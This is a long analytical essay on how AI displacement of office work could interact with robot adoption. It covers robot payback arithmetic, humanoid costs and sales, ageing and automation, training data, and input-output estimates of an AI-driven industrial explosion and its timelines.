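Mechanical switching eliminated one occupation, telephone operator, while offices were hiring, and many of the new jobs were clerical. AI could affect most clerical jobs at once, so displaced workers today may have fewer similar jobs available than the operators did. Young people have also been the first to lose opportunities this time, whereas in the 1920s and 1930s they adapted and the existing operators were harmed. If firms go from hiring fewer juniors to dismissing experienced staff, the operators' experience will become a closer comparison.

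People who lose a long-held job usually earn less for years. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), followed experienced workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms in the 1980s and found long-term losses of about 25 percent of their earlier earnings. Korinek and colleagues put the usual loss at 10 to 20 percent for people who find new work. Most of that loss falls on people who change occupation, as office workers moving into physical jobs would.

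Displaced workers lose more when jobs are scarce. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter added up the lost earnings of men who lost jobs in mass layoffs, giving less weight to later years. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay, while those laid off when it was above 8 percent lost 2.8 years. Unemployment in the extreme scenario is nearly 12 percent.

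Korinek and colleagues leave these losses out. In their model, a laid-off manager who becomes a bricklayer immediately earns what other bricklayers earn, but in practice the manager would start as a beginner.

Office workers also tend to have more to lose. On Dingel and Neiman's figures, jobs that could be done from home paid about 45 percent more on average than other jobs. If pay for other work rose by a third, as in the extreme scenario, an average office worker who moved would still earn about 8 percent less than without AI, even on an experienced worker's pay. That is only about 4 percent more than they would earn by keeping an office job at the reduced wage. These figures are rough because the two studies divide jobs differently, but they suggest that an office worker with a secure job would have little reason to spend two years learning a trade.

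A clerk may already earn no more than a builder, so if builders' pay rose by a third, moving into building would be a real gain. McKinsey expects more than 70 percent of the decline in employment to be in the lower-paid two fifths of jobs. Sales and office staff already move into other occupations almost three times as often as managers and professionals do. If physical work draws people out of offices, it will probably draw young people and clerks first, while managers and professionals stay in office work for as long as they can get paid for it.

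## When a robot is cheaper than a worker

An employer who can't fill a physical job doesn't have to wait for a former office worker to apply. The employer could buy a robot instead. Whether that makes sense depends largely on the payback time, which is how long the robot must work before the wages it saves, less its running costs, equal its price:

hours to pay back = price ÷ (q × wage − running cost)

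The wage and the running cost are hourly, and q is the robot's speed relative to a worker's. A robot with a q of 0.5 takes two hours to do what a worker does in one.

### From six weeks to seven years

Binder imagines a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock. The example favors the robot by assuming that it keeps up with a person, costs nothing to run and never stops. The robot works as many hours in a week as four full-time employees, so the owner also needs enough work to keep it busy through the night.

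Suppose instead that the robot works at a quarter of a person's pace, costs $3 an hour to run and works 16 hours a day. It now saves $7.50 in wages each hour, or $4.50 after running costs, and pays for itself in about 6,700 hours, or 1.1 years. If the worker costs $15 an hour, the robot saves only 75 cents an hour after running costs and takes 40,000 hours, or almost seven years, to pay for itself. Halving the wage makes the payback time six times as long because the running cost stays the same.

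The table gives the payback time in months for other wages and paces, with the same price, running cost and hours.

| Robot's pace (q) | Wage $15 | Wage $20 | Wage $30 | Wage $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | never | 62 | 21 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 82 | 31 | 14 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The rule multiplies a robot's pace by the wage, so if a robot becomes twice as fast and wages halve, it is as good an investment as before. Wages matter much less for fast robots than for slow ones.

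These figures also show how far robots could hold wages down. If the quarter-pace robot lasts five years, its price comes to about $1 for each hour it works, and running costs bring the total to about $4 an hour. Four of these robots do one person's work for about $16 an hour. Employers who can buy them have little reason to pay a person much more than that for the same task.

### Robots that need help

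The basic rule leaves out the people who put right a robot's mistakes. Let h be the hours of human help that a robot needs for each hour it works, and suppose the helpers earn the same wage as the worker it replaces. Then

hours to pay back = price ÷ ((q − h) × wage − running cost)

If h is as large as q, the robot uses as much labour as it saves, so it isn't worth buying however severe the shortage of workers.

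The robot maker Galbot has put robots in pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities, according to SigmaLive's *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters investigation from August. The robot has a head, arms and a torso on a wheeled base, and takes about a minute to fetch a product from the shelves. Galbot says it succeeds more than 95 percent of the time and usually fails because it can't grip the item. At 60 products an hour, that could mean up to three failures an hour. If a member of staff spent five minutes on each, h would be 0.25. At a $30 wage, a robot working at half a person's pace would then take 14 months to pay for itself instead of five, and one working at a quarter of a person's pace would never pay for itself. Galbot hasn't timed its robots against people, so we don't know their q.

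Remote control is the extreme case. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a press release from the industry's trade association, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), notes that humanoids often still need a human operator. With one operator per robot, h is 1, so the robot saves no labour. It may still be worth using where the work is dangerous or the operator lives somewhere with lower wages.

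Repairs can also wipe out the savings. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee describes a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If each repair cost $500, repairs would add about $4.46 an hour to the cost of the quarter-pace robot, leaving four cents of its $4.50 saving.

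### What robots cost and how fast they work

Prices for humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, vary widely. Chan (2026), in *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale*, reported for the Associated Press that some Chinese models cost less than $6,000, while Matrix Robotics of Shanghai charged about $99,000 for one with finely controlled hands. The bank Morgan Stanley put last year's average at $46,000 and expected it to fall to about $21,000 by 2050. Some startups have already announced general-purpose robots for less than $10,000, according to It Can Think's August blog post *What Would You Do if Labor Was Free?*, which argues that the main barrier is now intelligence and reliability, not cost.

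Factory models are still expensive. SigmaLive reports that UBTech, a Shenzhen company and one of the largest makers of factory humanoids, shipped 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and had $122 million in humanoid revenue. That is about $113,000 each, although the revenue may include services and other models. In January its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. A person also had to change the robot's hand between tasks, according to the interview as carried by The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026).

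With a q of 0.4 and the same running cost and hours as before, a $113,000 robot would pay for itself in just over two years if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker, and in about 19 years if it replaced a $10-an-hour worker. UBTech hopes to reach 80 percent of human performance, a q of 0.8, by 2027. At the same price, a robot that good would pay for itself in 11 months if it replaced the $30-an-hour worker.

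That is a manufacturer's target, and other reported speeds are lower. A staff member at a training centre in Liuzhou, southern China, that UBTech supplies told Reuters that robots did simple tasks at 20 percent of a person's speed or output, but thought they might catch up in two or three years.

A robot that works one shift a day takes twice as long to pay back its cost as one that works two. UBTech's newest model, the Walker S3, can run for eight hours on its battery, or one factory shift, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). UBTech's promotional videos show the Walker S2 changing its own batteries, so this limit may not last.

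Humanoids meant to fill gaps in the workforce need human-level dexterity and productivity, according to the IFR, as reported by The Robot Report. Under the payback rule, a robot can be worth buying even if it is less productive than a worker. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, thinks 80 percent of a worker's productivity might be enough, because robots don't take breaks or holidays. But a robot without the dexterity to grip the part produces nothing, however cheap it is.

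### Who is buying them

Estimates of how many humanoids companies sold in 2025 range from about 7,000 by the IFR to more than 13,000 by the research firm Omdia and about 20,000 by BofA Global Research. Part of the gap arises because the IFR leaves out consumer and military robots and counts only models taller than 140 centimetres. All three figures are tiny compared with the number of people who do physical work.

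Many of these robots weren't doing productive work. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that research institutions and companies seeking data to train AI bought many of them. Carmakers, among the most important early customers, were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in their plants, according to *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026).

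In China, which makes most of the world's humanoids, the state is a large customer. SigmaLive reports that Chinese governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items through nearly 1,000 public tenders in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. Sales to governments and state companies are evidence that officials want the industry to grow, but not that the robots save money. "A lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working," Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, said in March.

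Even so, sales are growing fast. UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids and related services was $87.6 million in the first half of 2026, more than 15 times what it was a year earlier, according to KrASIA's *UBTech's full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026). The state power company State Grid plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to maintain the electricity network. State media say each will save between $74,000 and $119,000 a year in labour costs. If that is right, even a $113,000 robot would pay for itself in about 12 to 18 months, before running costs. Nobody has yet reported whether the robots save this much.

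High wages give American employers some of the best reasons to buy robots, but in July the Trump administration banned imports of new Chinese humanoids, which Morgan Stanley estimates are on average at least 20 percent cheaper than those made elsewhere.

Most of the robots that replace manual labour today don't look like people. In 2025, factories had 5 million industrial robots in use, mostly mechanical arms, and installed more than 600,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. At the carmaker Geely's plants, arms and automated vehicles do all the key jobs on the assembly line, although Geely has tested humanoids on sorting and carrying.

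These machines make it harder to sell a general-purpose robot. A cheap arm fixed in place does most of a job, so a humanoid has to earn back its price on the rest, such as carrying parts to the arm. Homes and building sites have fewer such machines, so a humanoid could save more labour there, but they are also less orderly than factories. In Beijing, a cleaning company sends a human cleaner along with a robot that can fold clothes and change rubbish bags.

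### If office workers take the jobs

Displaced office workers could delay robots by taking physical jobs, which would hold down wages there. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, wages outside office work rise by about 34 percent if displaced workers are slow to switch jobs and about 7 percent if they switch freely. At a starting wage of $30 an hour, the quarter-pace robot would pay for itself in nine months in the first case and 12 in the second, compared with 14 without AI. Robots become more attractive in both cases because AI makes the whole economy richer.

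The effect would be larger if newcomers lowered the wage itself. Hand weavers' pay fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. A similar fall would cut a wage of $30 an hour to about $12, and the quarter-pace robot would then hardly cover its running costs. A robot working at 80% of a person's pace would still pay for itself in about nine months. An influx of workers can therefore delay the adoption of slow robots for years, but it would make little difference once robots work nearly as fast as people.

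Former office workers won't spread evenly across physical jobs, however. UBTech's chief executive, Zhou Jian, expects robots to start with factory jobs in harsh conditions that employers struggle to fill, according to CnTechPost's *UBTech CEO says robots will first replace hard-to-fill factory jobs* (2026). He said young people in China would rather deliver food. Zhou sells robots, so this is partly a sales pitch, but the reasoning is sound. If former office workers avoid the same jobs, foundries could be short of workers while hundreds of people apply for each delivery job, and employers would bring robots into the foundries first.

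AI could also make the newcomers better at physical work. If an AI on a worker's phone helps that worker do more in an hour, an unchanged robot becomes a worse substitute, since q compares the robot with a person. Forethought's phase of AI-directed human labour could therefore make robots less attractive while it lasted, unless wages rose as fast as workers' output.

### Ageing countries and their robots

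Countries with ageing populations offer the best modern test of whether a shortage of manual workers leads to more robots. Middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories, so as a population ages, factories have fewer of these workers to hire and more reason to automate (Acemoglu and Restrepo, *Demographics and Automation*, 2022).

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 60 countries from the early 1990s to the mid-2010s, and measured ageing as the ratio of workers aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. Ageing alone accounted for 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption among countries, and for 80 percent of the difference between Germany and the United States, according to *Study*, an article in MIT News, which Acemoglu's university publishes.

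Ageing countries might differ in other ways that encourage automation, and migrants may move to places with growing industries and make their populations younger. To address the migration problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 draft of *Demographics and Automation* uses past birth rates to predict ageing, since a country's birth rate decades ago is unlikely to depend on its later interest in robots. The results hardly changed, and they also held after adjusting for countries' initial income, wages and unionisation.

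Ageing countries also imported more automatic machine tools and welding machines but not more manual tools or computers, as we would expect if firms were replacing missing workers and not simply investing more. The effect of ageing was strongest in industries that relied most on middle-aged workers and had the most scope to automate. Within the United States, areas that aged faster had more companies that install and maintain industrial robots.

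The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2018 draft estimated that the United States would have closed only 25 percent of its robot gap with Germany if it had aged as Germany did, less than a third of the published figure. The draft also found that a rise of 10 percentage points in the ageing measure was associated with 0.9 more robots per thousand industrial workers over about two decades, compared with an average increase of three. Robot use did respond to scarcity, but slowly, and the robots involved were already on sale.

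Even the most automated country has far more factory workers than robots. South Korea, which has aged faster than any other country in the study, now has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or roughly one for every nine. That is about seven times the world average, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). An ageing workforce also doesn't guarantee that robot installations rise every year. In 2025 they fell by 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany, while they rose by 12 percent in the United States.

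Ageing reduces the supply of workers for physical jobs, whereas in the five-step argument laid-off office workers would increase it. The closest evidence on the effect of added workers is a 2011 study by Lewis that Acemoglu and Restrepo cite. In it, plants that made equipment and metal products adopted less automation in American cities that received more low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s. Those immigrants may have been readier to take factory jobs than a laid-off manager would be, so office workers would probably slow automation less, person for person.

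Acemoglu also suggests that robots' effect on workers depends on why employers adopt them. Germany, Japan and South Korea used robots largely to make up for a shortage of workers, and he thinks this may explain why their workers fared better than Americans, whose employers more often used robots to cut costs. If AI replaced office workers first, employers would be adopting robots while many people were looking for work, which is closer to the American case.

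### Moravec's paradox and the missing data

Moravec's paradox dates from the 1980s, when Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult than to make it see and move as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us even though they take an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard to us, but it may take a machine much less computation.

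Lee points out that dancing is hard for people but fairly easy for robots, while picking something up without crushing it is easy for people but hard for robots, because it takes exactly the right amount of force. A robot that can do a backflip may still be unable to pack a box of fruit, so videos of robots doing kung fu are poor evidence about when robots will take physical jobs.

The shortage of training data is a second obstacle. Companies trained language models on text that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of what people do with their hands. Vision-language-action models, which control many of the new robots, turn camera images and instructions into movements, and they need thousands of hours of examples from real settings. They also adapt badly, so a robot that has learned a task at one workstation may fail when the lighting, the angle or the object changes.

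Companies make much of this data by having people operate robots. At a centre in Liuzhou, a dozen trainers wearing headsets guide some of its more than 100 humanoids as they sort crates, pack noodles and make coffee. A novice might need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, while an experienced trainer might need 50. The centre aims to sell the data to factories, but three staff members told Reuters it had no clear path to profit.

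The analyst Poe Zhao, citing industry estimates, says robot companies have about 500,000 hours of high-quality data and need 100 million. If each hour of a trainer's work produced an hour of good data, about 50,000 people working full time could supply the rest in a year. If only one hour in 50 were usable, it would take 2.5 million people. The estimate of 100 million hours is a guess, because nobody has yet trained a robot that can do most physical work. But the calculation shows why data quality matters as much as the number of robots.

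People who take physical jobs could supply some of the data for training robots. The Chinese company ACE Robotics is already recording people at work in factories, shops and offices. If displaced office workers wore cameras so that an AI could guide them, as Forethought expects, they would create the same kind of record. These workers would slow the adoption of robots by lowering wages, but their recordings would help companies build better robots.

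### Whether the problem is the brain or the body

Binder thinks that robots are limited by a lack of intelligence, which an AI able to do every remote job could supply. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Language models now control robot arms and fly drones, and robots trained on recordings of human operators can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers.

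Binder also doesn't think that robots need excellent hands. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, so a capable mind can do a lot with a crude tool. Factories could also redesign work for machines, for example by fixing a tool directly to a robot's arm so the robot doesn't have to grip it.

Human hands rely on a rich sense of touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose argument comes up in the debate between Cotra and Lee, thinks engineers don't yet have sensors that could record it, so no amount of data from today's robots would teach human dexterity. Others reply that robots can use different senses. Many self-driving cars, for example, use lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

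If robots lacked only intelligence, they should work well when a skilled person controls them. Binder can point to remote surgery and undersea construction, where they already do. But the experienced trainers in Liuzhou still need about 50 attempts for each usable movement, which suggests that the hands, sensors or controls are also a problem, at least on ordinary humanoids. The evidence isn't decisive, because a movement may have to be cleaner to count as training data than to get a crate onto a shelf.

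Lee's other main objection is reliability, which intelligence alone may not fix. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days. He cites Starship, whose small delivery robots worked well on sidewalks when he visited the company six years earlier. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects the reasons include repairs, human help and low profit margins. Cotra also thinks a lack of intelligence held back self-driving cars more than their hardware did, which supports Binder on what the obstacle is. It doesn't support Binder on how long the obstacle takes to remove, since Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, took years to go from handling 99 percent of situations to being reliable enough to use.

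They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which is what workers know but nobody has written down. Lee's example is a chip factory, where a technician may know which setting prevents a certain fault in one machine. He thinks that if these technicians disappeared, others might need decades to restart the factories from textbooks. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on such tasks because it would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her answer is more convincing for chip factories, where each hour of production is worth a great deal, than for repairing old boilers, where every house is different and no single job would pay for the training.

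Cotra thinks it more likely than not that, within ten years, AI systems and robots could keep themselves running and growing without any human labour. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Replacing most manual workers would be much easier, so robots could take many jobs well before either date. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment to suit them.

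Lee expects partial automation first, with specialised machines doing 95 to 99 percent of a job and a person doing the rest. Employers would then need far fewer people for each building or delivery, but would still need someone on site. He gives the examples of climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables, which few accountants would want to do as a second career.

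## How fast robots could be built, and who would build them

Forethought expects a stage of AI-directed human labour, in which AI guides people through physical tasks. An accountant who has never connected a cable under a floor might then be able to do it. AI would also plan the work of whole factories and coordinate people on large projects. Many of the workers would be former office workers, because employers would no longer need to pay them for mental work.

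In its online summary, Forethought says this stage could raise physical output tenfold "within a few years". The more that guided people can produce, the longer an economy can do without robots, so the size of this gain affects when the fifth step of the argument would happen.

### Could guided workers produce ten times as much?

In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought estimates that more productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and extra manual workers would double it again. Together these would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to ten.

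The doubling from better workers is based on studies of people doing the same, mostly manual, job, in which the very best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Only about one worker in 700 is that good, so AI would have to raise nearly everyone to that level. AI advice can help a novice decide where to cut a pipe, but it can't replace strength or ten years of practice. Former office workers would also start well below average, so some of the benefit would go toward bringing them up to average.

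Better organisation is a more plausible source of gains, because planning and scheduling are cognitive work. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and the studies Forethought cites imply a gain of between 1.7 and 3.7 times. Part of the top firms' lead comes from better machinery, which Forethought allows for by assuming a smaller improvement. Another part probably comes from better workers, which are already included in the estimate.

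For the last factor, Forethought says only that extra workers "could easily be another 2X". Doubling the number of Americans in other occupations would require about 60 percent of people in management, professional, sales and office jobs to switch. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, those other occupations would grow by only 39 percent even if people could move freely.

More workers also need more equipment. On Kording and Marinescu's assumptions about how workers and equipment combine, doubling both the number of workers and how productive each one is multiplies output by about 2.2, not four, until there are more machines. If instead workers become 1.5 times as productive, organisations improve by a factor of 1.7, and a quarter more people do manual work with the same equipment, output rises to about 2.5 times its original level. That would still be an extraordinary gain for a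 few years, but it would leave much more for robots to do.

Forethought isn't sure that pay for physical work would rise, because many people might take it up. It thinks pay might become more equal, since AI guidance would make one worker a better substitute for another. That would help a former clerk and hurt an experienced joiner. People might also hate the work. In the debate with Cotra, Lee hoped that people wouldn't put up with a society in which AI made the big decisions and gave them orders through earpieces.

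### Why output might double every year

Human labor limits economic growth because people can work only so fast and can't be manufactured. Robots would remove that limit, and Binder has estimated how fast an economy could grow without it.

The estimate uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The latest full set covers 402 industries in 2017. For example, it shows how much the aluminium smelting industry spends on electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

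The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes back into production. For each product,

output = amount used up as inputs + replacement of worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

where g is the growth rate. The method finds the mix of industries that makes g as large as possible. With that mix, every industry grows at the same rate and nothing is left over.

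In a hypothetical economy, two industries are fully automated. One makes machines, including robots and buildings, and the other makes materials, including energy. Each year they produce 100 units of machines and 50 units of materials. The machine industry uses 40 units of the materials, and the materials industry uses the other 10. To produce at this rate, the machine industry needs 50 units of machines in place and the materials industry needs 75. A tenth of those 125 units wears out each year, so 12.5 of the 100 new machines replace old ones and 87.5 are left for expansion, which is 70 percent of the machines in use. Because the new machines soon start making more machines, output doubles in about a year.

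If people kept half of the surplus machines for their own use, as cars and cookers, the stock would grow by 35 percent a year and double in about two years. If each machine needed a human operator, any machines added after everyone had a job would stand idle. Binder argues that this is why today's economy consumes about four fifths of what it produces and spends most of its investment on replacing worn-out equipment.

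With the real tables, Binder also calculates that physical output would double about every year. A longer version, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), uses 398 of the industries and adds the cost of robots, computer chips, construction delays and poorer ores. The doubling time is 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they could in an emergency, and nine months if they never stop. At today's running hours, the doubling time rises to just over two years if robots and computing are ten times as expensive. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months, and so would the supply of goods and services to people.

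All of these results assume that machines can do every task in the industries that make machines, and that nobody invents anything new. The second assumption makes the estimate cautious, but the outcome depends on the first. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek agree that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth, and add that wages could then rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are. The person who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on a discussion forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, since input-output tables don't show when robots will be able to do a task such as wiring a house.

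### The first few years

An economy can't start growing at its maximum rate straight away, because it first has to change what it produces. The United States, for example, produces a lot of health care, retail and housing, but few of the machine tools and metals that a self-expanding economy would need. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (2026) models this shift across 71 industries, with an imaginary planner directing investment to grow the economy as fast as possible without lowering anyone's living standards. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest essential industries to grow, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. The table shows how long they take to expand if new equipment starts work immediately.

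| Utilities output | Today's running hours | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

If equipment runs round the clock but takes half a year to install, and half of output is invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

The result doesn't depend on a huge initial investment. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* also has a simple version in which investors put a share s of national output into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output then doubles after

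years = ln(1 + g × k/s) / g

where k is the value of equipment and buildings per dollar of yearly output. If s is 13 percent, roughly what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, doubling takes about five years. With a tenth of a percent it still takes only about twelve, because compounding does most of the work.

Binder expects physical goods such as cars and new kitchens to become more expensive while investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Higher prices would make it worth restarting idle factories, which would need workers before there were enough robots. People who had just lost an office salary would face these prices too, so even a well-paid job in the boom might buy less than expected.

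### Where the jobs would be

Robot factories would employ relatively few people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates what it would take to make ten million humanoids a year, about 600 times as many as in 2025. The factories would cover about 110 million square feet, about as much as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. About 40,000 people would build the factories, and between 40,000 and 120,000 would run them.

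Those staffing figures come from battery and car plants. Agility Robotics plans to have 500 staff in 70,000 square feet at RoboFab, the humanoid factory that Denain and Rivière use as a guide to floor space. At that ratio, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 people. Even that is only about 4 percent of the roughly 20 million American office jobs that disappear in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

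Ten million robots at $30,000 each would cost $300 billion, or about 1 percent of American GDP. If robot makers and their suppliers employed as many people per dollar as the average industry, they would employ about 1.6 million people, or about 1 percent of the workforce.

Most of the work would be building everything else, such as factories, power stations and mines. If the boom doubled spending on buildings and equipment from 13 percent of GDP, the same rule suggests it would need roughly another 13 percent of the workforce. This is about the number of office jobs lost in the extreme scenario, so the boom could in principle employ everyone who lost one, but many of the new jobs would be in trades that require a licence or years of practice. The factory jobs would be easier to get if, as Denain and Rivière think, most don't need advanced skills and companies could train people while the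 buildings go up.

Many of the jobs would also be outside the United States, where an American clerk couldn't easily take them. A new factory can open in six to nine months in China but takes two years or more in most Western countries. Retooling an existing American car plant takes six to ten months, so a laid-off worker in Kentucky, which has car plants, might have a better chance of getting one of these jobs than a worker in Manhattan.

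### Teaching, operating and repairing robots

Some people already earn money by producing training data for robots. Memories.ai, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, pays gig workers to film physical work and says its customers include three leading AI labs, according to Shao (2026), *In the Race for Robot Training Data*. Chinese companies are recruiting large numbers of people for similar work, according to Zhou (2026), *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*. In India, men and women film themselves doing household chores, according to Hadid (2026), *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*.

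The best figures on pay come from 凤凰网's *时薪多1块8，工人亲手教AI抢自己饭碗* (2026), a Chinese news article about Indian workers. The company Build AI has put head cameras on 14,000 factory workers and collected more than a million hours of video. A woman who sorts plastic in Delhi earns an extra 150 rupees an hour, less than $2, for wearing a phone on her head. A shoe-factory worker on 19,400 rupees a month gets another 300 rupees a day for recording, which would raise his pay by about 40 percent if he did it every working day. Companies sell unlabelled video for more than $7 an hour and carefully labelled video for $15 to $30.

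These sums are useful to the people who earn them, but they wouldn't replace an American salary. The founder of one Indian supplier says the same data costs at least three times as much in the United States, so buyers have good reason to get it elsewhere. The total is also small. Even at $30 an hour, the 100 million hours that robot companies are thought to need would cost $3 billion, about what 50,000 Americans earn in a year at $60,000 each. Many of the Indian workers don't know what the recordings are for.

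Operating robots pays better when it has to happen locally. In October, a San Francisco startup was offering $20 an hour to walk robot dogs along test routes, with no robotics experience required (Compton, 2026, *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*). That is within Forethought's range of $13 to $26 an hour for American labourers. Someone who operates a robot over the internet can live anywhere, which would push pay toward wages in the lowest-wage country with a good internet connection.

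Repair is a more promising source of jobs, because the amount of work grows with the number of robots in use. If ten million robots each needed an hour of repair a week, the work would take 250,000 full-time workers. If they needed an hour a day, it would take 1.75 million. But robots that needed so much repair would be poor investments, so manufacturers would try to eliminate these jobs from the start.

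### How long people would have

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year after full automation becomes possible. About 60 million Americans work outside management, professional, sales and office occupations. If each robot did the work of four full-time employees, 15 million robots could do all of their work. If robots worked at half a person's pace, it would take 30 million, and reaching that number would take perhaps another year.

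An electrician's apprenticeship in the United States takes about four or five years, so someone who began one when the boom started might qualify just as robots became plentiful. Robots would also go first to construction, machining and assembly, because Binder's self-expanding economy needs that work most. The trades with the highest pay during the boom could therefore be among the first to lose that pay, while care work and restaurants kept human staff for longer.

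Worldwide, the process would probably take longer. Denain and Rivière imagine a sudden breakthrough at the end of 2027 that lets robots do most manual work. They think factories could plausibly be making five to ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, with ordinary people running the expansion. If output then doubled every year from ten million, the world would have 500 million robots in early 2036, about eight years after the breakthrough. That would be enough to replace two billion workers if each robot did the work of four.

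Forethought expects the number of robots to double in about one year to a few years at first, then faster as robots get cheaper to make. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. According to the summary *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, Cotra expects a much shorter early stage. She expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. Such AIs could use human labour to build robots for themselves, and within one or two years might run chip factories, repairs and mining without people.

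All of these timelines start when machines can do nearly all physical work, and office jobs can disappear years before that. Someone who loses an office job in 2027 might have three or ten good years in a trade, depending mostly on progress in robotics.

### What could slow it down

Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows, because machines waiting for installation make nothing. In the two-industry example, a one-year wait before new equipment starts work would lengthen the doubling time from one year to about 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. When *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* set a separate delay for each industry, output doubled slightly faster. The weakness of these estimates is that their delays assume robots build faster than Western builders do now. With a one-year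 delay and only 30 percent of output invested, the first doubling of electricity takes nearly seven years.

The supply of parts is another limit. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, precise gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force. Even if every suitable gearbox in the world went into humanoids, factories could make only about 500,000 robots a year, according to Denain and Rivière. They expect suppliers to expand output two to four times by 2030 without a breakthrough, and perhaps 10 to 30 times with one. In the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry even with government funding.

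Advanced chips might be harder to produce quickly. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* objected that chip production could be the main obstacle to doubling every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment needed, but admitted that the 71-industry model might hide a shortage inside a larger category. Cotra told Lee that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, was not expanding fast enough for the demand she expected in a year or two. Nobody knows how much computing a robot's controller will need. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* relies on an estimate of the computing needed to match the human brain, and the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. Binder accepts that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably for a while.

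Energy would slow growth but probably not prevent it. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. Minerals matter less, because mining is only about 1 percent of output.

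Binder thinks regulation would delay robots but not stop them, because any state or country that allowed them would become far richer than its neighbours. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra similarly doubts that rules, culture or physical limits would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, since the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. Neither argument covers hospitals, homes or public building sites, where rules are stricter and customers are often voters. The American ban on new Chinese humanoids also shows that a government can slow its own access to robots for reasons other than protecting workers.

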